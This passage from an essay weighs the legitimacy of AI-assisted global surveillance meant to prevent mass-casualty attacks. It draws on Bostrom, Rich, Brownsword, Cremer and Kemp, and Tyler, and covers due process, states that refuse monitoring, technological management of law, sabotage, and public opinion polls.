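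An automated system would make it harder to give the accused a fair hearing. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, explains that American courts decide how much procedure to require by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. He suggests that automated systems should keep a meaningful record of their decisions and let people challenge the technology. An inspector that answers "violation" and then erases its memory does neither. A sealed copy of the evidence would help, but opening it for the accused might reveal the secrets the inspector was designed to protect.

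A record is useful only if people can understand it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that for a public decision to be legitimate, people must be able to participate in it and understand it. He separates the worry that officials hide how they collect and use data from the worry that nobody could follow an algorithm's reasoning even if officials published it. He doubts that either resisting such systems or adapting to them would fully solve the problem.

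Suppose a system flags a farmer because 4,000 weak signals, from her purchases to the way she walks, together exceed a threshold. Even if officials showed her all 4,000, she would still not know how to defend herself. Courts already accept DNA evidence that most defendants cannot assess, but a defendant can hire an expert to challenge it. If the enforcement AI understood biology much better than any person did, the farmer might not find an independent expert who could check its work.

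In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that discussions of AI governance focus too much on outcomes, and that legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy. They distinguish governing AI from governing with AI, and conclude that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI would damage legitimacy. A treaty could respect this by using AI to check whether a laboratory holds a listed virus, while leaving people to decide which viruses belong on the list.

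### Disasters that do not happen

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate for someone if she would better follow the reasons she already has by obeying it than by relying on her own judgement. A patient who wants to get well, for example, should usually follow a pharmacist's instructions about doses. Almost everyone has a reason to prevent a plague, and nobody can do it alone. On this view, a system that prevented plagues would have a strong claim to obedience whether or not anyone had consented to it.

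But people would struggle to tell whether the system was preventing catastrophic attacks. If the chance of one were 2% each year without the system, there would still be a 67% chance of twenty years without an attack. Twenty years of peace would therefore be weak evidence that the system worked. Its operators could describe plots they had stopped, but publishing the details might teach others how to carry them out.

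People would also have to agree on what counts as a good result. Bostrom acknowledges that if people thought everything they said was on the record, they might become more guarded and conventional. An intolerant majority could also use surveillance to impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. Two people could agree on how many lives the system saved but disagree about whether it was worth having, because one minds these losses far more than the other.

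### The state that refuses

Bostrom's hardest case is a country that refuses to monitor its people because it values their freedom or has a constitutional right to privacy. He says that if releasing a germ once could kill billions, the country would be "a delinquent member of the international community", even if its institutions were otherwise admirable.

Suppose 80% of a country's voters reject surveillance in a free referendum. If consent and fair procedure are what matter, their refusal is more legitimate than a dictator's decision to sign. But they would also be accepting the risk of a plague on behalf of billions of foreigners who had no vote, and the right to make decisions about one's own country does not obviously include a right to do that.

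Bostrom's wording would let the country reject the High-tech Panopticon if another mechanism prevented malicious use with virtually perfect reliability. The country might guard every laboratory that could make the germ, or allow foreign inspectors into those laboratories but not into homes. Security Council Resolution 1540 is a modest precedent. Since 2004 it has required every state, including those that never voted for it, to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, but it leaves states considerable freedom over how to comply.

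If no alternative worked, other states could refuse to sell the country dangerous equipment, or restrict travel from it, before considering force. Invasion might be worse than the risk it was meant to remove, especially if the country had nuclear weapons. If the country signed a treaty to avoid an unlawful invasion, the treaty would be void under the Vienna Convention, so the signature would add nothing to the system's legitimacy.

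Bostrom adds that protecting a vulnerable world does not necessarily require the ability to do so "using only fully legitimate means". For the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He is describing only what the hypothesis gives people reason to want, and he recognises that they may want legitimacy for other reasons. But the superpower would presumably decide when an emergency was dire enough, and the states it coerced would have no way to appeal.

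Waiting for consent could also be fatal. Bostrom notes that negotiations can drag on for decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. This is a good reason to negotiate emergency powers early, with limits and a judge that all parties accept, while a refusal would still do little harm.

### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry question whether a security system could act for humanity as a whole. In the past, people who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation often excluded those they considered savages. Whoever defines humanity's interests and chooses how to protect them acts as a sovereign. Hobson and Corry fear that the result would be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", and that a global security elite would act through existing inequalities between countries. For example, the states that designed a ban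 on dangerous research might exempt their own military laboratories.

They pose this partly as a question, and acknowledge that treating a threat as common to humanity might instead lead to necessary collective action. Their history is a reason to ask who writes the rules and who is exempt, but it does not show that people have no common interests, since a germ that kills billions would be bad for almost everyone.

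In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) ask who should decide which risks are worth taking. People who hope technology will free them from their biological limits see danger in slower technological progress, while others see it in faster progress. Some people will find the surveillance Bostrom describes appealing and others appalling, and an authoritarian state might take it over. Cremer and Kemp therefore object to assuming that this risk is acceptable before people with different moral views have discussed it.

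They also think that writers on human extinction too readily treat dangerous inventions as inevitable. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile uses of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. If governments can sometimes stop a technology early, the public should be able to choose that option before anyone asks it to choose between surveillance and disaster. But weather warfare needed aircraft and a government budget, so research into it was much easier to stop than the rediscovery of a bomb made of glass and metal would be.

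Defenders of Bostrom reply that his critics treat an analysis as a recommendation. Cremer and Kemp say he argues that extreme surveillance is needed, but he gives no overall verdict on it. He also warns readers that his brief treatment of the objections does not mean they are weak.

Cremer and Kemp anticipate this reply. They point out that Bostrom published in a policy journal, listed implications for policymakers, and promoted the idea on a popular podcast and in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. They are right that this was more than a private thought experiment, but his argument was still conditional. Their question about who decides is stronger than their description of his conclusion. It would be just as important if Bostrom had never taken a position on surveillance, because some government might take one.

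### Laws that nobody can break

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for regulation that leaves people no choice, such as a car that cannot exceed the speed limit, instead of telling them what they ought to do. *In the year 2061* (Brownsword, 2015) predicts that by that year it will be a significant means of regulation alongside law, morality and social norms. Walls and locks have always worked this way, and *Is code destined to supersede law?* cautions against exaggerating how new the change is.

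*Technological management and the rule of law* asks whether the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's principles for laws could also apply to technological controls. Fuller held that laws should, among other things, be public, clear, reasonably stable and possible to obey. A machine can block an act without anyone ever announcing a rule against it. A community could insist that the machine's operators publish a list of everything it blocks and change the list only through a public process.

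Rich accepts that nobody has a legal right to commit crimes. But he notes that people put up with some laws because they expect gaps in enforcement, and that some American jurisdictions have banned speed traps or red-light cameras. He also mentions a short-lived American rule that new cars must have a device to stop people from driving without a seatbelt. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended it in 1974. Many people who would have accepted a seatbelt law would not accept a car that would not start unless they buckled up.

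Breaking a law can also expose it as a bad one. Connecticut once banned the use of contraceptives. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on the ban because the state hardly ever prosecuted anyone. Later that year Estelle Griswold and a doctor, C. Lee Buxton, opened a birth-control clinic, and the police arrested them. Their case led the court to strike down the ban in 1965. If a machine had made contraceptives impossible to obtain, the clinic would not have opened and there would have been no arrests to challenge in court.

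Even if a machine makes a rule unbreakable, someone it blocks could still sue, and Rich expects challenges when a system blocks lawful speech or takes away something the law protects. But the court would have less evidence, because when nobody can break a rule, nobody can see whether breaking it causes the harm its supporters predicted.

Rich raises several other objections:

- Many crimes depend on what a person intended, which a machine cannot measure perfectly, so it will block some innocent acts, miss some guilty ones, or do both.
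- Punishment teaches people that an act is wrong, and this lesson may fade if nobody can commit the act.
- Lawbreaking sometimes prevents a greater harm, as when a captain enters a forbidden port in a storm. A machine could allow exceptions, but people could abuse them.

According to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich would allow perfect prevention of strict-liability crimes, which do not depend on the offender's intent. He thinks perfect prevention of most other crimes threatens people's freedom to think, even about committing a crime.

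### Whether the argument applies to mass killing

These objections are weak when the forbidden act is mass murder. Nobody needs to release a plague to show that a law against doing so is unjust, and people can learn that doing so is wrong without watching a trial. Rich notes that much of society would accept nearly any sacrifice to prevent the most serious crimes.

A machine would have to act on early steps, such as growing a microbe, that scientists also take for good reasons. Lawmakers could simplify the machine's task by banning possession of a particular virus without a licence, whatever the owner's purpose. The machine would then not need to infer anyone's intentions, and a scientist who was refused a licence could challenge the decision in an ordinary court. This would not work for a weapon made from household materials such as glass, because everyone would need a licence to own them.

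Governments might also find the machine too useful to reserve for one crime. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* warns that American authorities are developing technology that can find contraband in a bedroom drawer without searching the drawer. Because such technology need not examine innocent possessions, existing law might let the government detect and punish every offence without violating the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Selective disclosure could similarly make function creep harder to resist, because people whose privacy it protects have less reason to object when offences are added. A treaty that used the machine against mass killing would therefore need a short list of offences that no single government could extend.

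### Sabotage and cooperation

A system that people think illegitimate may also work less well. Mark Walker, for example, expected intrusive surveillance to provoke sabotage. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that rules on AI need support from its developers, because developers may follow only the letter of rules they regard as a nuisance.

In France, people have sabotaged a far milder system, speed cameras. During the "yellow vest" protests, which began in 2018 over fuel taxes, cameras across the country were painted, covered or burned. In January 2019 the interior minister said that nearly 60% of them had been put out of action. The attacks show how vulnerable equipment in public places is to an angry minority, but not that cameras alone provoke revolt, since many of the protesters had other grievances.

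Sabotage could be especially harmful to the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a camera. If only plotters covered their cameras, a covered camera would be almost proof of guilt. But if 1% of the world's 8.2 billion people covered theirs in protest, police would have 82 million people to check. Even if all 8,200 plotters in the earlier example were among them, only one in 10,000 would be a plotter. Protesters with no sympathy for mass murder could therefore make the plotters harder to find.

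There is some evidence that people obey more willingly when they consider an authority legitimate. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities legitimate reported obeying the law more, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. But these were self-reports, mostly about minor offences such as speeding and littering. In a 2017 review, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that researchers had not established that fairer treatment by the authorities causes people to obey the law more.

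Legitimacy would probably do little to dissuade someone who wanted to kill millions, but it could affect whether his sister, his colleagues or the shopkeeper who sold him the equipment would report something they noticed.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys find broad support for limits on AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 76% wanted international laws.

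People also support stricter limits in surveys by groups that campaign for them. In January 2025 YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about "superhuman" AI, and 64% thought developers should either never build it or wait until it was proven safe and controllable. The 64% figure combines these two positions, so it does not measure support for either alone.

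These questions are about what AI companies may build. Someone who wants to stop a company from training a dangerous model might still refuse to let inspectors read her messages or search her computer. Support for a ban is therefore weak evidence of how much monitoring people would accept to enforce it.

The answers would also depend on how pollsters described the monitoring. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked groups of Americans whether they supported the US government's collection of phone and internet data, and described the programme differently to each group. Mentioning terrorism raised support from 26% to 35%, and mentioning that courts had approved the programme raised it from 25% to 37%.
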